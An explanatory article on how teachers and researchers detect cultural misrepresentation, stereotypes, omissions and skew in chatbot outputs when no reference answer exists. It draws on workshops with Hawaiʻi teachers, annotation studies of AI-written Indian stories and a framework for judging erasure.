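# Identifying cultural bias in chatbot outputs when there is no reference answer

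## What is missing when there is no reference answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions about customs, stories, history and dress from all over the world, and teachers use them to prepare lessons on these subjects. Some of their outputs misrepresent a culture by getting a fact wrong, reducing a people to a few tourist images, or leaving somebody out. Cultural bias is misrepresentation that follows a pattern, usually one that favours the view of a dominant or outside group. Finding it is not routine because many questions about culture have no reference answer, meaning an agreed correct answer against which a person can mark an output (researchers usually call this "ground truth").

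In early 2025, a chatbot wrote a math puzzle for fifth-graders in Honolulu in which Malia and her friends go pineapple picking. Malia picks four more than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and altogether they pick 28. How many did each pick? For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed this puzzle to public school teachers in Hawaiʻi. How could a teacher tell whether anything is wrong with it?

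A teacher who has never been to Hawaiʻi can easily check the puzzle's arithmetic. If Kai picked *k* pineapples, then Leilani picked 2*k* and Malia 2*k* + 4, so 5*k* + 4 = 28 and *k* = 4.8. Leilani would have 9.6 pineapples and Malia 13.6, so the puzzle has no whole-number answer.

The pineapples are harder to judge because no calculation can settle whether they are a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues regard them as an offensive one because of the role pineapple plantations played in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, though the teachers did not all agree. Farms in Hawaiʻi do grow pineapples, so the detail is accurate. The complaint is that, of all the things a child in Honolulu might gather and count, the puzzle uses the one a visitor would probably think of first.

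### From training text to a description of a culture

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text and then adjust so that it gives useful replies. When somebody asks about Hawaiʻi, the model builds its answer piece by piece from what tends to follow such a question in that text. Some chatbots can also search the web, but their underlying tendencies still come from training. So a chatbot's answers about a culture depend heavily on who wrote about that culture and how often.

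*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) states that English and Western perspectives dominate the training text, so a model is far more likely to have been trained on text about Christmas than Diwali, or New York than Nairobi. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied this effect by having one model, OLMo-7B, describe the food and clothing of 110 cultures and comparing the results with its training text. The model produced more items it had memorised in connection with a culture when that culture appeared often in the text, and produced none for some rarely mentioned cultures. It also favoured extremely common items whichever culture the researchers asked about. Li and colleagues limit their findings to this one model's training text, but the findings show one way a description can go wrong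 even when nobody has written anything false.

Writing by outsiders can also affect the point of view a model writes from. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models write interview scripts in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. Another language model, chosen for its agreement with two human annotators, then sorted the scripts by whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. For the United States, the reporter was an insider in over 88 per cent of scripts on average. For Papua New Guinea, the reporter was an outsider in 73 to 94 per cent of scripts, depending on the model. The most distinctive words included "inclusion" and "individualism" in the American scripts, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" in those for Papua New Guinea. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models, but the kind of fault carries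 over. A reporter who asks about ceremonies has made no error, and a person reading a single script would have little reason to object. The slant appears only across many scripts, which is why one stereotyped detail is at most a misrepresentation and would be a bias only if it kept recurring.

### What an audit usually relies on

An audit is a deliberate check of an AI system's outputs for faults. The auditor typically gives the system the same input many times, or many related inputs, and examines the outputs. In an ordinary audit, the auditor judges them mostly by comparing them with a reference answer. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), for instance, tests models with multiple-choice questions in 14 languages, and some of the questions depend on local knowledge such as festivals, food, laws or social norms. Native speakers help check and label the questions. A program can then score the model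 by comparing its choices with the correct options.

A reference answer lets someone who knows nothing about a culture grade answers about it, because someone who does know has already decided what counts as right. Without a reference answer, the grader needs that knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people graded free-form answers about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southeastern Nigeria. Each answer received up to two points each for truth, richness, quality of language and fit to the situation. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 4.3 points out of 8. That score is useful, but its accuracy depends on how well the graders know Igbo culture, and readers can't tell that from the score alone.

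In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that bias is a deviation from a standard. When a system makes decisions about people, that standard can come from outside the system, such as from a law, a benchmark or a statistical property. General use of a chatbot has no such standard, so calling its output "biased" leaves unstated what it is biased relative to. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82 per cent of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of the term. Murray-Rust and colleagues propose dropping the word for language models and asking instead what position a model's outputs come from.

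That goes too far for a teacher who has to decide whether to approve a worksheet. Parts of an output often do have a standard, as the 4.8 pineapples show. Where there is none, a reviewer (anybody who judges an output) can still state the standard they are using. For example, a teacher might say, "This puzzle uses a plantation crop where my students would expect taro." Another teacher can check that claim and reject it if the students don't expect taro, whereas if the first teacher says only "This puzzle is biased," the two may end up arguing about what "biased" means.

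### Three situations behind one phrase

People mean one of three things when they say a cultural question has no reference answer, and each calls for a different check. Several accounts may be legitimate, one account may be right but nobody can determine which, or the answer may exist but the reviewer does not know it.

Hawaiian stories, or moʻolelo, can have several legitimate versions. They began as an oral tradition and carry lessons about the values and norms of the Hawaiian people. The National Park Service's *Moʻolelo (Stories)* notes that after so much retelling, the versions vary, sometimes significantly. If a teacher learned one story about Pele, the volcano deity, and a chatbot gives a different one, the difference alone does not show that the chatbot made a mistake. The teacher can ask whose version it is. One of the Hawaiʻi teachers phrased this check as "who's your teacher?",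 because a reader who knows who taught the teller can decide how far to trust the story. An output can fail this check by presenting one version as the only one, or by piecing together a version that no teller would recognize as their own.

The question of where Kamehameha I, Hawaiʻi's first king, is buried does have one right answer, but nobody has been able to find it. According to Archaeology's *Kamehameha I, King of Hawaii* (2013), trusted lieutenants hid his bones in a sacred cave after his death in 1819 and kept its location secret. Ke Alakaʻi's *Oahu locals discuss the lost tomb of King Kamehameha I* reports that cultural and historical experts regard any attempt to find the grave as grave robbing.

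Here the reviewer should check whether the output states more than anyone could know. An output that names the cave with confidence is at fault even if it happens to name the right one, so the reviewer doesn't need to know which cave is right. Other unrecorded knowledge is sometimes available from an elder who is willing to share it. In that case the reviewer should ask, and accept a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues asked a chatbot for a picture of an ʻohe kāpala and showed teachers the result, which misrepresented the object. The teachers in one workshop could not have caught the error because they had never heard of an ʻohe kāpala, though a short search finds descriptions of it. University of Hawaiʻi Maui College's *Ohe Kapala* (2023) quotes the Hawaiian Dictionary's definition, a piece of bamboo carved for printing tapa, or bark cloth. The Penn Museum's *Bark Cloth Stamp* is a catalogue entry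 for a strip of bamboo 39 centimetres long and less than one wide, plain on one side, with a pattern of seven diamonds on the other. A reviewer in this situation needs to look the object up or pass the picture to somebody who knows it. An accurate picture need not match the museum's stamp, since other stamps carry other patterns. The Maui college page also mentions modern uses on stationery and jewellery, so a picture would not be wrong just because it showed a stamped card.

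Confusing these situations leads reviewers to make mistakes. A reviewer who treats ignorance as a difference of interpretation will accept a false picture of a bamboo stamp as "one version". If the reviewer instead treats the version in the school library as the reference answer, they will tell a child's grandmother that her version is wrong. The situations can feel identical because in each the reviewer has nothing to compare the output with. Failing to find an answer online is weak evidence that nobody knows it.

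A single topic can also involve more than one of these cases. The location of Kamehameha's grave is secret, but accounts of the burial differ. *Archaeology* names Hoʻolulu and Hoapili as the men who took the bones, while in a passage by the historian S. M. Kamakau, quoted in Ke Alakaʻi, Hoapili travels by canoe with Keōpūolani and meets the keeper of the cave. An evaluator would need to check a chatbot's paragraph on the subject sentence by sentence.

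### The Hawaiʻi workshops

Teachers in Hawaiʻi face these problems in their work. Since 1978, the state constitution has required public schools to offer a programme of Hawaiian language, culture and history. The same provision, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Hawaiian Education Program* (1978), calls community expertise a "suitable and essential means" to that end. Such expertise is a form of community knowledge, which is what people know about a culture from living in it or being taught by its members. According to Zhao and colleagues, the Department of Education's own mandate to bring Hawaiian culture and language into classrooms dates from 1987. The Board of Education strengthened it in 2015.

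Meanwhile, the Hawaiʻi State Department of Education gives its staff access to Google's Gemini and NotebookLM. Caires (2026) reported in November, in *AI makes its way into Hawaiʻi education curriculum*, that department officials want children to learn to use AI responsibly from an early age.

Zhao and colleagues held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi, one of which runs a Hawaiian-language immersion programme. Twenty-two teachers took part, in groups of four to seven. All but one had used AI, and 15 had used it in their teaching. Each workshop began with the teachers' experience of AI and a short presentation on its uses and biases. The teachers then discussed their concerns, looked at sample outputs, and sketched tools that might help them find problematic ones.

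The samples were real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. The teachers saw the pineapple puzzle, the picture of the ʻohe kāpala, a generated image of a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi", and a conversation between a student and a simulated Captain James Cook, the British navigator who died in Hawaiʻi in 1779. The researchers had refined this selection through two rounds of feedback with educators in Hawaiʻi. They did not tell the teachers what kind of harm to look for, and the teachers found faults ranging from invented facts to one-sided history.

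This design suits the study's purpose of learning what teachers worry about and what tools they would want, but it cannot show how often chatbots get Hawaiʻi wrong. The researchers picked the outputs, and the teachers heard a talk that covered bias before seeing them. The teachers volunteered and came after school hours, so colleagues who dislike AI or seldom use it may have stayed away. All taught elementary school on one island, and the workshops did not include students, administrators or cultural practitioners. The outputs date from early 2025, so they don't show what a current model would draw or write.

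Others have raised the same worry as these 22 people. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), an earlier study of educators in Hawaiian schools, one participant objected to getting Hawaiian-language material "from a Western perspective".

For the question of how to judge an output, the most useful part of the Hawaiʻi study is its record of what made judging hard. Three of the researchers, all of them outsiders to Hawaiian culture, went through the transcripts, notes and sketches and labelled recurring themes. Five of the labels concern difficulties in identifying harm:

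| Difficulty | Count in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Identifying the harm takes community knowledge | 20 |
| People disagree about what is biased | 11 |
| Data and sources on Hawaiian culture are lacking | 9 |
| Reviewers lack confidence in their own judgement | 7 |
| There is no reference answer to compare with | 5 |

The counts show how many times something was mentioned, not how many teachers mentioned it. One talkative teacher can account for several mentions, so 20 mentions may have come from fewer than 20 of the 22 teachers. Zhao and colleagues also state that they were looking for patterns rather than frequencies, so the ranking deserves little weight.

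The need for somebody who knows the culture has the highest count, and the absence of a reference answer has the lowest, though it sounds like the most fundamental difficulty. Part of the gap may be vocabulary, since a teacher who asks who taught a proverb's author is describing a missing reference answer without calling it one. Another part may be that these teachers often faced the same situation as with the bamboo stamp, in which somebody at another school or in the next workshop could have told them what was wrong with the picture.

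## Recognising incorrect and superficial depictions

A reviewer can find some faults just by reading the output. When Zhao and colleagues labelled the Hawaiʻi teachers' concerns about chatbot outputs, incorrect or invented content came up most, with 19 mentions. Surface-level depictions of Hawaiian culture came up 13 times, the specificity of cultural details 7 times, and irrelevance to Hawaiian culture 6 times. Another 6 mentions concerned connotations, such as the implication that Hawaiian culture is part of history. The teachers also worried about omissions and Western narratives, which are harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

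Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, drew up a more detailed list of faults with readers in India. They had GPT-4 write English stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life, set in places the readers came from. Nine people discussed the stories in focus groups and 15 read them individually, marking whatever seemed wrong and explaining why. The researchers then grouped the comments into seven categories:

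| Category | What it covers | Example that a reader marked |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wrong account of an object, custom or belief | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya, an ornament only for the bride and groom |
| Unlikely scenario | An event that is possible but that local people would hardly expect | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | A stereotype, exaggeration or romantic image | Pupils in Rajasthan wear festival clothes to school |
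| Oversimplification | A vague description of something distinctive | A meal includes "Kolkata fish curry" |
| Factual error | A wrong fact that anybody could look up | A character visits a market in Guntur that does not exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | Wrong spelling, grammar, words or mixing of languages | A character calls an aunt "phuphaji", which means the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | A contradiction or a gap in the plot's reasoning | The conductor of a school bus hands out a paper ticket |

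All 24 readers came from one academic institution, and their average age was about 24, so older people or people outside a university might have added to the list. Representatives of five African communities contributed to a separate taxonomy in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026).

The categories overlap. Festival clothes at school, for instance, are both unlikely and a cliché. People also don't always agree on which category applies. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers marked faults in 1,050 chatbot answers written for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. When people sorted a sample of 191 faults into categories, their agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A reviewer should therefore put more effort into writing down why something is a fault, which another reader can check, than into choosing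 its category.

### Incorrect details

An incorrect detail is one that people who know the subject would call untrue. A teacher in Hawaiʻi used ChatGPT to organise the moʻolelo that a class read during the year. One of these stories was about the Polynesian demigod Māui and the finding of the Hawaiian islands. ChatGPT's account included Māui capturing the sun, which belongs to a different moʻolelo. The teacher noticed because the episode was familiar, but a colleague who knew neither story would not have seen the error.

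Moʻolelo differ from teller to teller, so a legitimate variant can look exactly like this. But the teacher asked about stories the class had already read, so the class's text served as the reference answer. If the teacher had asked for any story about Māui, the sun's presence would have proved little, and the reviewer would have had to find out whether any teller joins the two episodes.

Many incorrect details in the Indian stories involved real things put in the wrong place or used in the wrong way. One story served khakhra, a Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast, but a reader pointed out that people typically eat it ready-made. Another put stalls selling chicken tikka near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where selling meat would violate religious custom. A quick search would confirm that khakhra is Gujarati without revealing the mistake, so a reviewer should check whether a thing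 exists and also who uses it, when and for what.

Other details belong to a different culture. One story listed bisi bele bath, a spiced rice dish, among the dishes of Andhra Pradesh, though the dish comes from neighbouring Karnataka. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* tests for this kind of mistake with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include the customs of other ethnic groups, Western defaults and generalisations about Africa as a whole. A reviewer can ask whether any specific detail really belongs to a neighbouring culture, to the West or to no particular culture.

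A reader's objection shows an error only if it contradicts the output. One story described Latur, a district in Maharashtra, as known for "agricultural prosperity", and a reader objected that Latur is prone to drought. Both could be true, because a district can farm well in most years and still suffer droughts.

### Wrong or unnatural language

The teachers also noticed faults in chatbots' Hawaiian. A native speaker would never put some of the phrases in a letter, and some words lacked their ʻokina, the consonant pronounced as a brief catch in the throat. These mistakes matter most in immersion classes, where all teaching is in Hawaiian.

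A missing ʻokina is easy to see but doesn't show that the content is wrong. The University of Hawaiʻi Maui College page on the bamboo stamp is titled *Ohe Kapala*, without the ʻokina or the long-vowel mark, but it quotes a sound definition. The reviewer should correct the spelling and judge the content separately.

Whether a mark matters also depends on the language, and even on the word. For *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), an evaluator compared pairs of transcripts in Hausa, a West African language. Where two versions differed only in special Hausa letters, the evaluator recorded a mistake in one case but not in another. The evaluator also objected to the apostrophe in "za'a", which should be "za a". Both mistakes were in transcripts the researchers used as the reference answer.

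Phrasing that looks odd to an English speaker can be good Hawaiian. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) describes an AI analysis of questions from a Hawaiian-language assessment, in which the AI misjudged constructions that might be errors in English but are "highly valued language skills in Hawaiian". A reviewer who knows only a little Hawaiian could make the same mistake. Mixing languages can also be natural. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), evaluators of text in Tulu, a language of southern India, distinguished natural mixing from contamination, which requires fluency, and accepted 68 per cent of the uses of certain loanwords.

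Obvious language errors may also distract readers from subtler cultural ones. *JuICE* separates errors that are easy to verify from those that take more interpretation, such as an unsuitable tone or association. Interpretive errors made up 69.7 per cent of the errors readers found in English answers for the United States, but only 36.1 per cent in Bengali answers for Bangladesh. One explanation the paper offers is that conspicuous language errors in the Bengali answers distracted readers. A reviewer can guard against this by correcting the language first and then rereading the text.

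### Accurate details that are still superficial

A superficial depiction relies on the few things that outsiders associate with a culture, even if each is accurate. The pineapple puzzle is an example. Teachers in one workshop told Zhao and colleagues that pineapples often appeared in AI outputs, even though they "don't represent us at all". The teachers wanted something from their pupils' lives, such as kalo (taro). Teachers also raised the pineapple's link with colonisation.

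Superficiality and offensiveness are separate objections to the puzzle. It would be superficial even if the plantations had harmed nobody, because pineapple is an outsider's idea of Hawaiʻi. The plantations' history could still make the puzzle offensive to a family that eats pineapple every week.

Replacing "pineapple" with "kalo" would not be enough to fix the puzzle. People grow kalo mainly for its underground part, so children would pull it up rather than pick it, and changing only the noun would turn a superficial detail into an incorrect one. Apart from the fruit, only the names and the mention of Honolulu tie the puzzle to Hawaiʻi, so changing those details would make it suitable for a class in Ohio.

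One sign of a superficial depiction is an unrequested detail that keeps appearing. A teacher said that AI images of Hawaiʻi always contained people in hula skirts, even when the request did not mention them. Another sign is that the chatbot can say little beyond well-known examples. One teacher found that a chatbot knew the famous song "Aloha ʻOe" but was "a little bit lacking" on anything more specific.

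Including pineapples isn't always a fault. They would belong in a lesson about the plantations, and some teachers in another workshop looked at the puzzle and said they "don't see it being biased".

The teachers want local material because much of what they have is written as if their pupils lived on the mainland. Standardised tests mention snow days and basements, and one teacher's pupils ask what a basement is. These details are irrelevant to the children, but the pineapple puzzle shows that material meant to be relevant can still be superficial.

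Bhagat and colleagues classify many such details as clichés, and their instructions to later readers note that a cliché "might be correct". In one story, the smell of filter coffee wakes a man in southern India. "Yes we drink coffee, but not always filter coffee," a reader commented. Another story, set in Kerala, put its main character in the school's Kathakali group. A reader considered Kathakali, a dance form from Kerala, too specialised for casual performance at a school. Both details would pass a fact-check because they belong to the region, but the readers objected to the choice of detail, and one of them commented, "I would say the writer is not from India."

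A depiction can also be oversimplified without containing a false statement. People in Kolkata do eat fish curry, but the city's many fish dishes have their own names, and "Kolkata fish curry" is not one of them. Another story used the general Indian term "rangoli" for the decorative art at a Kolkata wedding, where the local word is "alpana". A useful cue is a phrase that would work just as well with another place name, as in "Chennai fish curry".

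General words are sometimes better, though. One story described a valley in Manipur, in northeast India, as dotted with stone temples. A reader recommended writing just "temples", because hardly any temples there are made of stone.

A detail can also be possible but hard to believe. *JuICE* describes a story set in Bangladesh that puts its character in a coffee shop, when any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. In the Indian stories, a school greeted its pupils at morning assembly with a dhol, a drum that schools don't typically use for this. But a story can have a reason to include something rare. One reader marked a solar-powered loom as very rare in villages, though the character was bringing it to help artisans weave more efficiently, which makes more sense if they don't already have one.

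### Living culture shown as past

Some outputs depict a living culture as if it belonged to the past. Teachers in one workshop described a generated image of a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi" as "old-fashioned" and "like how it would look in the 80s". They also asked for a picture of a hukilau, a traditional Hawaiian way of fishing, and got a line drawing in a historical style. They got more contemporary and realistic pictures only after changing the prompt. In both cases, the cue is that the output shows a different period from the one the user wants.

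Two images are weak evidence of a general tendency. A classroom that looks like the 1980s may just have dated furniture, which has little to do with Hawaiian culture. A line drawing would be fine for a lesson on how people fished two centuries ago. The hukilau picture is the better example because, as far as Zhao and colleagues report, nobody had asked for a historical scene. A story about Kathmandu in the Indian study is an even clearer example. It described a local economy that runs on barter, with apples exchanged for grains and wool for spices, and a reader asked, "Is this story set in the Middle Ages?"

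A detail can be accurate and common but still have the wrong associations for people who know the culture. Zhao and colleagues classify this fault under connotations. In one example from *JuICE*, a story presents jasmine as a pleasant smell in an Indonesian city, but for Indonesian readers the scent suggests funerals and ceremonies. In India, by contrast, a reader couldn't understand why a story kept mentioning jasmine. So a reviewer can't apply one country's list of suspect details to another.

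### How often readers in India found faults

Bhagat and colleagues used their seven categories to measure how common the faults were. They recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages across India, all native speakers of the languages they judged. Six models wrote stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indian languages, from prompts about markets, weddings, festivals, family conflicts and similar subjects. Each annotator received five stories set in the place they knew, marked any faults, chose a category for each fault and explained the choice.

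The annotators marked 2,925 faults in 540 stories, an average of 5.42 per story, or about one for every five sentences. They found at least one fault in 88 per cent of the stories. The models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so these rates do not describe current models.

The researchers generated 540 stories, five for each of the 108 annotators, so apparently only one person read each story. A story therefore counted as faulty if that reader marked one thing in it. The researchers report no measure of agreement on the marked passages, and a second reader might have rejected some marks and added others. The instructions also asked for anything "weird or out-of-place", including clichés and plot mistakes as well as cultural errors. The 88 per cent is best read as the share of stories in which a trained local reader found something to object to.

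*JuICE* has a stricter design. Two native speakers read each answer, and a fault stayed in the data only if every human who checked it agreed. People found an average of 2.26 faults per answer. *JuICE* covers other countries and tasks, and a language model had removed grammatical errors from the answers beforehand, so this average doesn't show that the Indian annotators were too severe.

The Indian stories had more faults in languages with less digital text. Compared with English, they had 56 per cent more faults in a middle group (Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil) and roughly four times as many in a group with fewer resources, which included Telugu, Marathi and Urdu. Much of the increase came from language errors.

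Cultural inaccuracies, by contrast, fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the middle group and 0.4 in the group with the fewest resources. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the drop to the stories having fewer cultural details that could be wrong. It may also be partly due to annotators overlooking cultural errors when they had many language errors to mark, as *JuICE* suggests happened with Bengali.

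Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more fault than stories set in cities of a million or more. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most. The researchers suspect that the models' training text contained less about small places, which would fit the pattern Li and colleagues found in OLMo-7B.

### Why the fewest faults may not mean the best story

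A model can avoid cultural mistakes by writing little about the culture. To allow for this, Bhagat and colleagues counted the cultural markers in each story, meaning details that signal a culture, such as foods, garments, rituals and forms of address. They then worked out what share of the markers the annotators had found fault with:

| Model | Faults per story | Markers per story | Share of markers misrepresented | Markers per sentence |
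|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 1.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 1.8 |

Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults per story, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's stories contained almost twice as many markers. Multiplying the averages suggests that each model misrepresented roughly four markers per story (8.6 per cent of 45.7 for Llama and 4.5 per cent of 87.1 for Gemini). Gemini therefore got about 83 markers right in an average story, compared with about 42 for Llama.

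GPT-4.1 had two-thirds more faults per story than Llama because its stories contained more detail for readers to object to. But it misrepresented a slightly smaller share of markers. When the models are ranked by this share, Llama drops from first place to fourth.

Bhagat and colleagues suggest that Llama might be writing generic stories with little cultural nuance. Judging by their figures, the explanation is at least partly that its stories were short. Llama used 2.1 markers per sentence, the same as Gemini, but dividing markers per story by markers per sentence gives about 22 sentences for an average Llama story and 41 for a Gemini one. Gemma used the fewest markers per sentence. A simple count of faults favours a model that offers less cultural detail, whether its stories are short or vague. A reviewer comparing two worksheets should therefore also consider how much cultural detail each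 one gives the pupils.

The share of misrepresented markers treats every marker as equally important, even though people disagree about which ones matter. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), native speakers of English, French and Chinese rated the relevance of cultural markers in AI-written narratives from 1 to 7. Ratings of the same marker differed by an average of 1.79 points, and agreement was only 0.376 on the kappa scale.

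Asking for an overall impression can help. The Indian annotators rated how relatable each story was from 1 to 5, and Gemini's stories averaged 4.1 against 3.3 for Llama's. Across all the stories, those with more faults tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.27), so readers' impressions evidently depended on more than the number of faults.

A model may make a mistake in a story even when it has the relevant knowledge. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked faults into questions, the models answered about 77 per cent of the English ones correctly. In the Igbo study, similarly, Llama 3.3 answered 99.0 per cent of the English multiple-choice questions correctly, but even the best model earned little more than half the points for free-form answers. A high score on a cultural quiz is therefore weak evidence that a model's stories or worksheets will be accurate.

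### Results for newer models

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, August 2026) covers newer models than the Indian study and differs from it in several other ways. It put 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Saudi experts wrote the questions and established a reference answer for each. Models earned points for each part of the reference answer they covered and lost points for errors. Average scores ranged from 42.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 53.1 per cent for Kimi K3.

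The scorers recorded 466 faults in 124 answers. The largest group, at 37.3 per cent, was framing that was misleading or unclear but not outright false, such as the wrong level of formality. Omissions made up 18.0 per cent and irrelevant additions 13.5 per cent. Invented content accounted for 11.2 per cent and attributing something to the wrong region or community for 3.4 per cent, so a reviewer looking only for these two faults would have caught about one in seven of the total.

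One of the questions shows how an answer can mislead without inventing anything. A Saudi who replies "abshir" to a request means "consider it done", but the word literally means "rejoice". An explanation based on the literal meaning would give a real sense of the word but leave the user unsure whether the other person had agreed to help.

These scores do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers revised or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial. They also do not report how closely the scorers agreed, which matters most for framing, the category that depends most on judgement. All the researchers work at one company, Perle. The results cannot show whether models have improved since the Indian study, because that study assessed long stories, while Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues mostly tested explanations of difficult phrases.

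## Establishing that something has been left out or skewed

The teacher who noticed that ChatGPT had put Māui's capture of the sun into the wrong story could point to the sentence, which would have been impossible if ChatGPT had left out an episode instead. In the Hawaiʻi workshops, Zhao and colleagues counted 11 mentions of erasure, which means leaving out or playing down people, events or views that an output should have included. They also counted 5 of skew, which means giving some people, views or themes more weight than a stated baseline supports.

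Any output leaves out most of what could be said about its subject, so an omission proves very little by itself. A paragraph about Honolulu, for example, can reasonably omit the bus timetable. The reviewer also has to show that the missing material belonged in the output, which requires having a better output in mind. A reviewer who has never heard of an event will not notice that it is missing, and one who does notice may still struggle to explain why a short answer should have included it.

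### What a claim of erasure needs

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things a reviewer has to specify before claiming erasure. Under its definition, erasure happens when an output that ought to reflect certain knowledge gives a person, group, event or idea less prominence than a better alternative would. The alternative is better because it does less to continue an unjust or otherwise undesirable pattern.

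The main example is a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". A better version would be "police officers shot and killed him". The summary contains nothing false and mentions an officer, but a reader can't tell who fired. Critics have documented the same omission in news reports about police killings.

Liu and colleagues also give an example that fails their test. A news article described thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed foreign tourists. It identified some victims as Chilean or Chinese and the suspects as southern European, but an automatic summary left out where any of them were from. The summary clearly played down nationality, but Liu and colleagues could not identify a harmful pattern that the omission would continue, so they did not call it erasure. They were also not sure that including the nationalities would have made the summary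 better.

They reached the opposite verdict on a summary of an attack in a Florida bar. According to the article, a white man told another customer that the bar was "not for blacks" and hit him with a bottle. The summary described the victim as white. Liu and colleagues argue that this is erasure because American media often underreport or misreport racist attacks, and the mistake makes this one no longer look racist.

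The researchers developed the definition from a literature review and discussions among themselves, but did not test whether different reviewers using it would reach the same verdict. Applying it still requires someone to decide which patterns are harmful.

### The chatbot's account of Captain Cook

Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. In the answer they printed, Cook was welcomed at first, "tensions grew over time", and his visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. They then gave two facts that the answer omits, citing Anne Salmond's history *The Trial of the Cannibal Dog* and History.com. Cook tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the aliʻi nui, or ruling chief, of the island of Hawaiʻi. His crew also brought venereal diseases and tuberculosis, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

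A better answer could use those facts: "Hawaiians welcomed Cook at first, but his crew brought venereal disease and tuberculosis that killed thousands of them. In 1779 Hawaiians killed Cook after he tried to kidnap Kalaniʻōpuʻu, the ruling chief of Hawaiʻi island."

With that alternative in hand, a reviewer can fill in all six components:

| Component | What the reviewer specifies | In the Cook example |
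|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the output may have erased | The harm that Cook and his crew did to Hawaiians |
| Object of analysis | What the reviewer is examining | ChatGPT's two-sentence answer |
| Background conditions | The pattern that ought not to continue | Accounts of Hawaiʻi's history that favour the Western side |
| Base knowledge | What the output should reflect | Published histories of Cook's visit |
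| Alternative | A better output | The two sentences above |
| De-emphasis | How the output plays the target down | It omits the kidnapping and the diseases, and "tensions grew" gives no cause |

ChatGPT's answer has 26 words and the alternative has 35, so brevity is a weak reason for leaving out the kidnapping and the diseases. The kidnapping is the more serious omission because it helps explain Cook's death, which the answer mentions. Somebody could reasonably argue that the diseases belong in a longer answer about the consequences of the visit. The word "tragically" also skews the account, since Cook's death is the only loss it describes.

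Most of the evidence for the background conditions comes from teachers. One teacher told Zhao and colleagues that accounts of the American takeover of Hawaiʻi give the US government's side, and asked about the last Hawaiian monarch, "But where's the perspective of Queen Liliuokalani?" A sceptic might also want a survey of textbooks.

The base knowledge would be different if the words came from a character. For instance, the simulated Cook in the workshops presented his exploits in Hawaiʻi as feats of navigation. This boastful portrait may be faithful, and it would be strange for Cook to condemn colonialism. A better alternative might be a note outside the role-play, or a second conversation with a simulated Kalaniʻōpuʻu. The boasting would still mislead a child who took it for the whole history, so the reviewer needs to know what else the lesson contains.

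### Skew depends on the baseline

Whether generated pictures of a classroom in Hawaiʻi are skewed depends on what the reviewer compares them with. Teachers in two of the workshops commented on who was in them. One said that everybody seemed to be Polynesian, "where Hawaiʻi is so much more than just Polynesians". Another noticed that there were no white children, although "like 30% or something" of the pupils at the teacher's own school were white.

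Suppose the baseline is the school's pupils and the teacher has guessed correctly that 30 per cent of them are white. If a picture showed five children chosen at random from that school, the chance of seeing no white child would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With ten children it would be about 3 per cent. One picture of a small group is weak evidence of skew, but several pictures in a row without a white child would be strong evidence. The school could replace the guess with its enrolment figures.

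The state's population is a different baseline. Zhao and colleagues note that Hawaiʻi has the highest proportion of multiracial residents of any US state. An all-Polynesian class looks wrong by this measure too, but adding a few white children would not fix it. The comparison is also harder to make, because generated children have no actual ancestry and nobody can tell a child's ancestry from a picture.

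A third possible baseline is the culture that the class is studying. A teacher preparing a lesson on Hawaiian culture may want a picture of a group of Hawaiian children. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that showing many Hawaiians can help prevent erasure, but add that it can also understate the islands' diversity.

The prompt asked for a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi", which is a place, so the first two baselines fit better and the teachers' complaint is fair. The same picture could be fine on a worksheet about Hawaiian customs.

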